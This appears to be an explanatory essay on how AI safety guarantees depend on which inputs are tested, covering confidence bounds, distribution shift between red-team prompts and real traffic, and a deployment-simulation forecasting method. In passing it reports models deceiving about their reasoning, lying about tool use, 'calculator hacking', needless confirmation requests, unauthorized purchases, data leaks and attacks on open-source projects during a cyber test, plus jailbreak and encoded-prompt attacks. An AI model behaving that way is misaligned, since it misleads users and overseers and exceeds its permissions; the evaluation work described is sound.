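# Which population of inputs a deployment safety guarantee should be about

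## What does a safety guarantee assume about the inputs it covers?

A statistical safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim based on testing, such as "fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs lead to a harmful output". A developer or outside evaluator runs the system on a sample of inputs, and a person or classifier marks each output as harmful or acceptable. The evaluator then uses the count of harmful outputs to calculate an upper limit on how often they occur, at a stated level of confidence. This limit is called a certificate. Developers publish test results of this kind when they release a model, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence.

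A certificate describes the population its sample came from, just as a poll of pensioners describes pensioners. For an AI system, that population is made up of inputs, which are the questions, documents and instructions that people or programs send to it. The reference population of a guarantee is the set of inputs it covers, together with how often each one occurs.

### The harm rate is an average over inputs

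Write x for an input and h(x) for the probability that the system's output to x counts as harmful under a fixed scoring rule. Language models generate text partly at random, so h(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1: the same prompt may produce a refusal on one run and dangerous instructions on the next. If P is a population in which input x has frequency P(x), the harm rate on P is the average of h over that population:

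R_P = E_P[h] = the sum, over all inputs x, of P(x) × h(x)

The model and the scoring rule determine h, but the people who send the inputs determine P, so the same model can have a different harm rate for each population of users. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 questions about drug doses and 1 in 1,000,000 other questions. Its harm rate is about 1 in 2,000 at a hospital where half of all questions concern doses, and about 1 in 900,000 at a travel agency where 1 in 10,000 do.

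Measured scores show the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, in an evaluation from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), cited in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026). A user who sends nine easier questions for every harder one would see errors about 13% of the time, and a user with the reverse mix would see them about 41% of the time.

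Kaur concludes that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers elicit the outputs, how they score them, which threats they have in mind and how they sample. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the point for attack success rates, the fraction of attempted attacks that a judge marks as successful. Such a rate estimates a quantity that is defined only once someone specifies what counts as success, what the attacker may do and which distribution of harmful prompts the attacks start from. A population can even consist of one prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give rigorous bounds on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a single fixed prompt. The only randomness is the model's own, and the bounds don't cover any other prompt.

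### Independent and exchangeable samples

A finite test can support a statement about R_P only if the sample relates to P in a known way. The usual requirement is that every test input is drawn from P and that no draw changes the odds for any other. A tester who picks 520 requests from a log with a random number generator, allowing repeats, meets this requirement for the population of requests in that log.

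A tester who writes 20 templates and fills each with 26 different topics also ends up with 520 prompts, but these are not independent. A model that refuses one version of a template will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives the standard correction for this clustering, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. With m = 26 and a modest ρ of 0.1 the divisor is 3.5, and the 520 prompts carry roughly the information of 149 independent ones. (Kaur treats this as a first approximation, to be replaced by a model of the dependence where clustering matters.)

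Exchangeability is a weaker condition. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain it informally as the idea that a sequence "is equally likely to appear in any order". Formally, the joint probability distribution stays the same under every reordering of the items. In a safety test, the condition has to hold for the test and deployment inputs combined, so swapping a test input with a deployment input must not change the joint distribution.

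Exchangeability holds if an evaluator shuffles a year of logged requests, tests the model on half of them and treats the other half as the deployment. The two halves are not independent, since if every request that makes the model fail lands in the test half, the other half has none. They are still exchangeable because the shuffle gave every request the same chance of landing in either half. Exchangeability fails if the evaluator tests on January's requests to support a guarantee about June, and in March a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) spreads through an online forum. January's and June's requests then differ in a way that no shuffle would have produced.

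Exchangeability alone supports a limited guarantee. Suppose n test inputs and one future input are exchangeable. A clean test followed by a harmful output requires exactly one failure among the n + 1 inputs, in the last place. The failure is equally likely to be in any place, so the probability of this sequence is at most 1/(n + 1), or 1 in 521 after 520 tests. This limits the joint probability of a clean test and a harmful next output, not the harm rate of a model that has already passed. For example, suppose a test consists of 520 copies of one randomly chosen prompt, and the model always gives a prompt the same answer. The outcomes are exchangeable, but the tester has learned about only one prompt. Limiting the rate itself requires independence or something close to it.

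### What a clean test proves

Safety tests of well-behaved models often find no failures at all. Suppose n independent inputs from a population produce no harmful output. If the true harm rate is p, each trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and the whole run is clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. Taking a 5% chance as the cut-off gives (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

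p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were higher than this, fewer than one test in twenty would produce no failures. The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests, not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the bound. That probability would also depend on what one believed about the rate before testing.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for small medical trials. They consider a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients, and an added treatment that might prevent it. At 90% confidence, which replaces 0.05 with 0.10 in the formula, seven patients with no hearing loss are enough to conclude that the rate with the added treatment is below 31%. Seven patients would be too few to rule out a harm that affects 1 in 20.

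The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n when n is large. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it to calculate an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant showed.

Kaur applies the formula to AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts. No harmful outputs in 520 independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. To certify a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 trials without a harmful output. Shorter tests are easy to pass by luck. A model that fails on 1 input in 1,000 has a 59% chance of completing 520 trials without a failure. Published bounds differ slightly by convention. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower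 limit, so their upper bound for 520 trials without a harmful output is 0.71%.

### The step from test to deployment

All of this concerns Q, the population that supplied the test inputs. Let P be the population of inputs the system receives in use. A clean test bounds R_Q, but the public and anyone deciding whether to release the system want to know R_P.

Kaur shows that without a further assumption, the test places no upper bound on R_P. The argument uses only a set of inputs, A, that contains all the model's failures. Mathematically, A can be extremely rare in Q and very common in P. For example, a model might answer plain text safely every time but answer harmfully whenever a request arrives in an encoded form such as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. A would then be the set of encoded requests.

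| | Share of test population Q | Share of deployment population P | Chance of a harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 99.999% | 80% | 0 |
| Encoded text | 0.001% | 20% | 1 |
| **Harm rate** | **0.001%** | **20%** | |

A test of 520 draws from Q finds no harmful outputs 99.5% of the time, and the tester then correctly certifies that R_Q is below 0.57%. In deployment, however, one output in five is harmful (R_P = 20%). A larger test doesn't help, because extra draws only sharpen the estimate of R_Q, and the guarantee should be about R_P. With 29,956 draws, the test still finds no harmful outputs about 74% of the time, which lowers the certified bound on R_Q to 1 in 10,000, but R_P is still 20%.

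Two populations can look very different and still have similar harm rates, if the model fails about as often on the inputs missing from the test as on those in it. That may well be true of some mismatches, so the example may not be typical. But the tester cannot tell from Q whether it is true of a particular mismatch, because Q contains almost nothing from the region in question, and would need other evidence. Encoded text is a plausible input, since Kaur lists encoded prompts among the published methods of attack. Kaur also found two public attack benchmarks measurably separated from a sample of real user queries.

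The linking assumption is the assumed relationship between Q and P. The simplest version is that they are the same population and stay the same, so test and deployment inputs are exchangeable. Weaker versions, such as a known limit on how far P departs from Q, can sometimes support a corrected bound.

Some certificates make their link explicit. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies the error rate of a judge, a model that checks another model's outputs for safety. The certificate requires the test sample and future deployment samples to come from the same distribution, which may include adversarial prompts. It also requires the weights, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and decoding procedure of the model being checked to stay fixed. If a deployment change alters the certified distribution, the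 certificate must be computed again. The conditions on the model matter as much as those on the users, because a new system prompt can change h even if users behave exactly as before.

### Natural, adversarial and mixed traffic

For a public AI service, the mismatch that matters most often lies between people who use the system and people who attack it. Natural traffic consists of inputs from people who use a system for their own ends, without trying to make it fail. Adversarial traffic consists of inputs that someone wrote or chose to make it fail. A live service receives mixed traffic, a blend of the two, and the attack share, written ε, is the adversarial fraction. The harm rate of the blend is a weighted average:

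R_mixed = (1 − ε) × R_natural + ε × R_adversarial

Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100,000 natural inputs and on 5% of adversarial ones. If 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, the overall failure rate is about 6 in 100,000, and a guarantee of "fewer than 1 in 10,000" is true. If 1 input in 100 is an attack, the rate rises to about 5 in 10,000 and the same guarantee is false, even though the model and its ordinary users haven't changed. In both cases, attacks account for most of the harm.

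There is no sharp line between the two kinds of traffic. Kaur describes deployment as a mixture of ordinary use, "misuse-like requests" and deliberate attacks. Someone who asks in plain words how to make a weapon is pursuing their own goal, but is also asking for an output that the scoring rule counts as a failure. Anyone who states a value for ε has to say which kind of traffic includes such requests.

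### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, in which the tester looks for failures so that programmers can fix them, from operational testing, in which the tester runs the program on inputs drawn from the distribution it will meet in use and measures how often it fails.

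Operational testing depends on an operational profile, which Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defines as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". In practice it is a list of uses with probabilities that add up to 1. For a telephone service, Musa (1999) gives a probability of 0.18 to a voice call that someone answers and 0.15 to a fax call. The profile is the P in the harm-rate formula, and Frankl and colleagues likewise define a program's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs on which it fails.

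Frankl and colleagues compare fault-hunting with operational testing in a simple model. A program has one group of inputs that make it fail, which users hit once in 1,000 inputs and a skilled fault-hunter hits once in 20. Programmers repair the whole fault as soon as a test exposes it. After 100 tests, the fault-hunter has a 0.6% chance of having missed the fault, compared with 90% for the operational tester. Fault-hunting therefore leaves the better program, but the hunter's hit rate is fifty times the rate users experience, and a different hunter would have a different rate. Frankl and colleagues write that if testers choose inputs in any way other than by the operational profile, the probability of hitting a failure "bears no necessary relation" to the probability of failure in use.

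The number of faults is also a poor measure of reliability, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao describes a classic study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

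Red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave, is debug testing in this sense, and Zhao places benchmarks built from deliberately hard tasks closer to debug testing too. Both are good ways to find things to repair. For a claim about use, Zhao gives a hypothetical standard under which a version of a customer-support chatbot is accepted for billing disputes with a specified population of customers only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. By the zero-failure formula, 119 conversations without a serious failure would meet this standard if they were independent draws from the disputes those customers actually bring. Red-team conversations are not drawn that way, so 119 of them without a serious failure would not meet it.

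The profile is hard to know. Frankl and colleagues warned that even for conventional programs, a crude approximation takes considerable effort. The users of a general chatbot have different intentions, languages and conversation histories, and the mix changes over time. Zhao therefore asks for a profile that states its date and its gaps. Zhao also leaves attackers to a separate security argument, whereas Kaur counts them as part of the deployment population.

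## How much does the measured risk change when the test inputs change?

Developers have begun to publish harm rates for the same model on more than one population of inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in April, contains a clear pair of figures.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on challenging prompts, which are conversations from real use selected because earlier models had handled them badly. The model scored 0.822 on harassment, meaning that 17.8% of its replies broke OpenAI's harassment policy. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 write the last reply in conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, and estimated that 0.056% of conversation turns would break the same policy. The first rate, about 1 in 6, is about 320 times the second, about 1 in 1,800. A guarantee that fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies break the policy would be true for the representative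 traffic but badly wrong for the challenging prompts.

### Risky contexts and failures within them

The harm rate on ordinary traffic depends on how often a risky context comes up, and on how often the model fails once it does:

harm rate = (share of turns in risky contexts) × (failure rate in those contexts) + (share of other turns) × (failure rate in other turns)

If GPT-5.5 never produces harassment outside risky contexts, and the challenging prompts are a fair sample of the risky ones, then 1 turn in 318 must be risky to give an overall rate of 0.056%. The second assumption is doubtful, because OpenAI picked the challenging prompts for their failures. If the model fails in only 2% of the risky contexts that users really create, 1 turn in 36 is risky. The two published figures fit either combination of how common risky contexts are and how often the model fails in them. The combination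 matters because a new group of users could make risky contexts ten times as common, which would raise the harm rate almost tenfold.

Testing a model on inputs that caused past failures can greatly raise its measured failure rate, even if nobody attacks the model. For example, a model that fails 20% of the time on 1 input in 100 and never fails on the rest has a failure rate of 0.2% on ordinary traffic. If testers collect the inputs it failed on and run the same model on them again, it fails 20% of the time, because all of those inputs come from the risky 1%. The measured rate is now 100 times the ordinary rate. In general, if P is the distribution of ordinary traffic and h(x) is the chance of failure on input x, a model that retries its own logged failures has an expected failure rate of E_P[h²] / E_P[h]. This is never lower than the ordinary rate, E_P[h], and it is much higher when a few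 kinds of input cause most of the failures.

### Differences in counting and scoring

The change in inputs may not explain the whole factor of 320. The 17.8% is a share of selected test conversations, while the 0.056% is a share of all conversation turns, so a long conversation counts many times in the second figure. The two tests may also have used different graders (the models that label each reply as acceptable or not).

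Changing the scoring rule can move a harm rate as much as changing the inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for 54,218 coding tasks drawn from its employees' past work, with each flagged reply graded for severity. Astra received a flag of severity 3 or higher on 0.063% of the tasks and a flag of severity 1 or 2 on 13.62%. Counting the milder flags as failures too would make the harm rate more than 200 times as high on the same inputs.

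The "hate" score in the GPT-5.5 card depended on both the test inputs and how they were graded. GPT-5.4 scored 0.943 on the challenging prompts in this category and GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, so the apparent failure rate more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI found that the lower score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and such translations do not break its policies. The fall therefore reflected how many translation requests were in the set and how the grader treated them. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 1.000 on hate, with the scores of the three older models unchanged. OpenAI had by then merged its hate and harassment tests, and it warns that graders and datasets change over time.

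Comparisons that change only the wording of the input avoid most of these problems. The UK AI Security Institute ran one on Astra, and OpenAI includes the results in its card. The model had to solve hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as attacks on open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500, a rate about 30 times lower. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so neither rate necessarily applies to real systems, but that doubt affects both sets of runs.

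### Why there is no standard conversion factor

If challenging prompts always exaggerated the rate in ordinary use by the same factor, a developer could divide the measured rate by that factor to get the ordinary one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures to check this for GPT-5.4. Its production rates were observed in conversations with the model after its release in March 2026, not forecast.

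| Category | Failures per 100,000 production turns | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% | 60 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% | 330 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5.7% | 150 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 2.9% | 180 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 13.7 | 16.9% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 3.4% | 280 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% | – |
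| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.0% | – |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.3% | 350 |

The ratio ranges from about 60 to about 1,200, and the order of the categories also changes. Graphic violence is the second most common failure on challenging prompts but the fifth most common in use.

In two categories, the model failed in production but on none of the challenging prompts. A set of a few hundred prompts can easily miss a rare failure, even if its prompts are harder than average. The 0.57% bound from 520 trials without a failure, for example, is 50 times the production rate for non-violent wrongdoing. Williams and colleagues could see these failures because they had about 700,000 production conversations.

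Other kinds of failure give much smaller ratios. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, reports rates of deception, meaning replies that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. Monitors that read the model's reasoning judged GPT-5.2 Thinking deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic and in 5.4% of a set that OpenAI labels "adversarial". The ratio is 3.4, and for GPT-5.1 Thinking it was only 1.5. The label is slightly misleading, because the card describes the set as representing traffic that had led to deception before, which means challenging prompts rather than attacks. A common failure also leaves less room for a large ratio, since a rate of 1.6% can rise at most 62-fold before it reaches 100%.

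Test prompts can even be easier than real ones. On cybersecurity requests, GPT-5.2 Thinking broke policy on 3.4% of prompts from production traffic and 0.7% of synthetic ones. The two older models in the same comparison also did worse on the production prompts. Yet in this card, OpenAI measures gender bias on more than 600 prompts that it chose to be ten times as difficult as standard traffic, then divides the result by ten to estimate bias in typical use. The spread of ratios elsewhere suggests that a fixed factor like this needs checking for each kind of failure and each new model.

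The factor of 320 for GPT-5.5 is uncertain. In April, OpenAI estimated 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for the successor model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the two models to produce disallowed content about equally often overall, and it had significantly changed its estimation method between the two estimates, so much of the drop probably comes from the method. If GPT-5.5's rate was close to 8.6, the ratio for harassment would be about 2,000.

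### How far public benchmarks are from ordinary use

Researchers outside the large developers rarely have production rates, but they can compare the text of benchmark prompts with the text of real queries. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, using two methods. The first, TF-IDF, represents each prompt by the words it contains, giving more weight to distinctive ones. The second uses a neural network to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

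Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. Their similarity to real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. Part of this gap is expected, because ordinary queries cover so many subjects that they would differ from almost any narrow set. But Kaur also found the collections separated when comparing them as whole distributions. By this comparison, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from ordinary queries (0.014 to 0.020). A developer who passes both benchmarks has therefore tested against two different populations of attacks.

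Kaur states that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, so the distances don't measure how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. A good attack benchmark might well be far from ordinary queries and close to what attackers send. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. A distance between texts also doesn't establish a difference in harm rates.

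### When a new model looks better on one population and worse on another

Many release decisions turn on whether a new model is safer than the old one, which seems a less demanding question than its exact harm rate. The answer can still depend on the inputs. The GPT-5.2 card compares deception rates for two successive models on six sets:

| Test inputs | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
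| Production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Traffic that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing images, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing images, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

In the missing-image tests, OpenAI removed the images from a benchmark of questions about images and measured whether the model tried to answer anyway. Some prompts demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the format instead of explaining that it had no image. OpenAI considers part of the rise on coding tasks arguably benign. In some of those tasks, the request did not match the code supplied, and the model tried to write the whole program from scratch.

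A short calculation shows when such a reversal matters. Write h_old(x) and h_new(x) for the two models' chances of failure on input x. The change in the harm rate on population P is

E_P[h_new − h_old]

If the new model is at least as safe on every input, its measured risk is no higher for any population of inputs. The comparison can reverse only if the new model is safer on some inputs and less safe on others. GPT-5.2's deception rate fell by 6.1 percentage points on production traffic and rose by 54.5 points on requests with missing images and a strict output format. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the new model would be more deceptive overall on a mix of ordinary traffic and such requests if those requests made up more than about 10% of the total. A business that feeds scanned forms to the model and wants only a number back might be in that position if uploads often failed.

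Challenging prompts do not reliably show whether a model update will raise or lower the failure rate in production. Williams and colleagues compared changes on challenging prompts with changes in production across three successive model updates and nine categories. In 13 cases the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the rate on challenging prompts moved in the same direction in 7 of them. Forecasts based on replaying past conversations had the right direction in 12. Three of the six misses on challenging prompts were in the extremism category, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt. In the other three, the two rates moved in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, failures on sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on challenging prompts but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns in production.

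Challenging prompts and ordinary traffic have continued to give different results in later releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.047% of that model's outputs on ordinary traffic would violate the harassment policy. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on the challenging harassment prompts but had a higher estimated failure rate on ordinary traffic, at 0.056%. That rise is small enough that it could come from the estimation method, which OpenAI called experimental. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, failures on challenging prompts about gore rose from 20.0% to 29.2%, while OpenAI found no significant change in gore on simulated ordinary traffic. OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content on that traffic, from 0.05% to 0.07%, although the score on challenging sexual-content prompts barely moved. It tested many categories at a lenient significance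 level without correcting for the number of tests, so a single significant result like this could be chance.

Results from different populations can also agree on whether risk fell. In simulated workplace tasks with deliberate traps, GPT-5.6 Sol caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. On the replayed coding work of OpenAI's employees, serious flags fell from 0.135% of tasks to 0.063%. OpenAI thus found an improvement on both, though the failure rate fell by a factor of 5.5 on the first and 2.1 on the second, and the two tests count different events.

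Prompts selected to defeat particular models also bias the measured risk. OpenAI built one set of jailbreaks by using attacker models to break its past models, and it says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on this set are expected. A new model can look better on such a set partly because nobody selected the prompts to defeat it.

### When different inputs give the same ranking

The best evidence that the choice of inputs sometimes matters little comes from *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). The two OpenAI researchers collected replies from 15 models from four developers to 10,000 prompts in WildChat, a public set of conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking of the models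 with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to test for dangerous behavior such as deceiving users or resisting oversight.

Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.973, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both. The inputs were very different, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

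Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two tests and do not choose between them. Behavior on ordinary prompts may reflect a general tendency toward safety that carries over to high-stakes situations. If so, easy-to-run tests on everyday conversations would provide some evidence about rare and serious failures. The more cautious explanation is that common faults, such as made-up facts or poor judgment about when to refuse, largely determine Petri's overall score. In that case, both tests measure general quality, and their agreement is weak evidence about serious failures.

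The second explanation seems to fit better with the category results above, where a model often improved on one kind of failure and got worse on another, since an overall score can hide such changes. Newer models also tended to score better on both tests, which may account for some of the agreement. In addition, the judge was an OpenAI model and may have favored replies from other OpenAI models. Repeating the WildChat ranking with a different judge, o3, reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

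Rankings from different populations agree less well for similar models and specific failures. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's own recent models within each of 18 categories, the correlation between the rankings on WildChat and on real production traffic averaged 0.57, even though both consist of ordinary use. This fits the calculation for old and new models. If one model is safer on nearly every kind of input, it will rank first on almost any population, but if two models have different weaknesses, their order can change with the mix of inputs.

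Even a perfect ranking of models doesn't show how often any of them causes harm. If every model failed 100 times as often on Petri's scenarios as on WildChat, both sets of inputs would rank the models in the same order. A developer could use either set to choose between two models with very different failure rates, but to promise "fewer than 1 in 10,000", the developer would have to measure the rate on the population the promise covers.

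## Can past conversations stand in for future ones?

A guarantee might cover only natural traffic, the conversations people will have with a new model for their own ends after its release. For many kinds of harm, ordinary use is arguably the population that matters most. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6* (2026), cares little whether someone can trick a model into a hateful statement, so long as hateful outputs are rare in practice. Nobody can sample a new model's natural traffic before its release, but a developer with a running service has a log of last month's conversations.

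The log contains the old model's replies, but the guarantee is about the new model's. Deployment Simulation, a method that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published in June 2026, addresses this by having the new model answer old messages. The results describe future use only if past conversations resemble future ones. The researchers could check this because they also had the later conversations.

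### How the replay works

Call the model in service Y and the candidate model X. The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with Y. For each one it keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discards the rest.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that imitates the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI does not yet track.
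4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the grading instructions for each category and counts the failures. The failure rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders score real conversations with X, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

Let D_Y be the distribution of prefixes in the old model's traffic, D_X the distribution in the new model's traffic, and h(x) the probability that X's reply to prefix x is a failure. Then

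forecast rate = the average of h(x) over D_Y

actual rate = the average of h(x) over D_X

In the terms used earlier, D_Y is the test population Q and D_X is the deployment population P. The linking assumption is that the two distributions are close and that X behaves the same way in the imitation environment as in the real one.

The method replays one reply at a time and does not simulate what the user says next. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they tried several turns in preliminary experiments.

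The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, of which eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the final forecasts were blind, but they came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model.

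### How good the forecasts were

For large changes in disallowed content, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Its one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose. Neither method did much better than chance on the 14 smaller changes, where the replay was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

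The forecasts were also fairly close to the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and model, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that correlation is easy to achieve, because fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism and almost any method would rank them correctly.

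A harder test is whether the replay beats the assumption that nothing will change. Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 turns:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
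| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which the old rate could not have shown. But for fabricated facts and calculator hacking, assuming no change would have been more accurate. Across the 20 categories, the replay had no overall advantage (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true. The replay scored better in 11 categories but worse on average. This score gives more weight to common failures, and the two large misses outweighed the success on tools.

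Williams and colleagues point out that the replay was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is weaker support for the replay than it seems, because the old rate is bound to do badly in categories selected for having changed, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times the forecast. The forecast rate is well within a promise of "fewer than 1 in 10,000", while the actual rate breaks it. Replaying more conversations would only have measured the wrong rate more precisely.

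The audit for new kinds of failure did better, on limited evidence. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release. In about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, the audit found nothing new. If it detects every kind of failure that occurs at least ten times, this result rules out new kinds more common than about 3 per 100,000. The main evidence for that sensitivity is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

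### Where the errors came from

An error can come from the prefixes or from the imitation environment. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Write r(X→Y) for the rate when X answers prefixes from Y's traffic, and r(X) for X's actual rate. Then

r(X→Y) / r(X) = [r(X→Y) / r(X→X)] × [r(X→X) / r(X)]

The first factor on the right changes only the prefixes. The second compares the simulation with reality on the new model's own traffic, so it measures the environment. The two can partly cancel. If one doubles the forecast and the other halves it, the forecast is right by luck.

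The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, GPT-5.4's worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging for using past conversations, because developers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference, which OpenAI has since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind the live service. In July, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and found a median error of only 1.2, mostly consistent with sampling noise.

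That July figure comes from a test of the simulator, not of a forecast. OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much in the meantime. A developer that keeps improving its method loses the track record that would show how far to trust the method, unless the developer also reruns the old version.

The environment is hardest to imitate when a model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to files, servers and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. In a trial on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees, a judge model had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. At first the judge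 chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from a perfect imitation, once the simulator had the original transcript, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

### Does passing hard tests imply safety on ordinary inputs?

Many developers test mainly on difficult inputs. A natural argument for this is that a model that behaves well on the hardest cases should behave at least as well on easy ones. The argument is valid if inputs can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, the model fails more often on harder inputs, and ordinary inputs are easier than test inputs. The harm rate on the test is then an upper bound on the harm rate in use.

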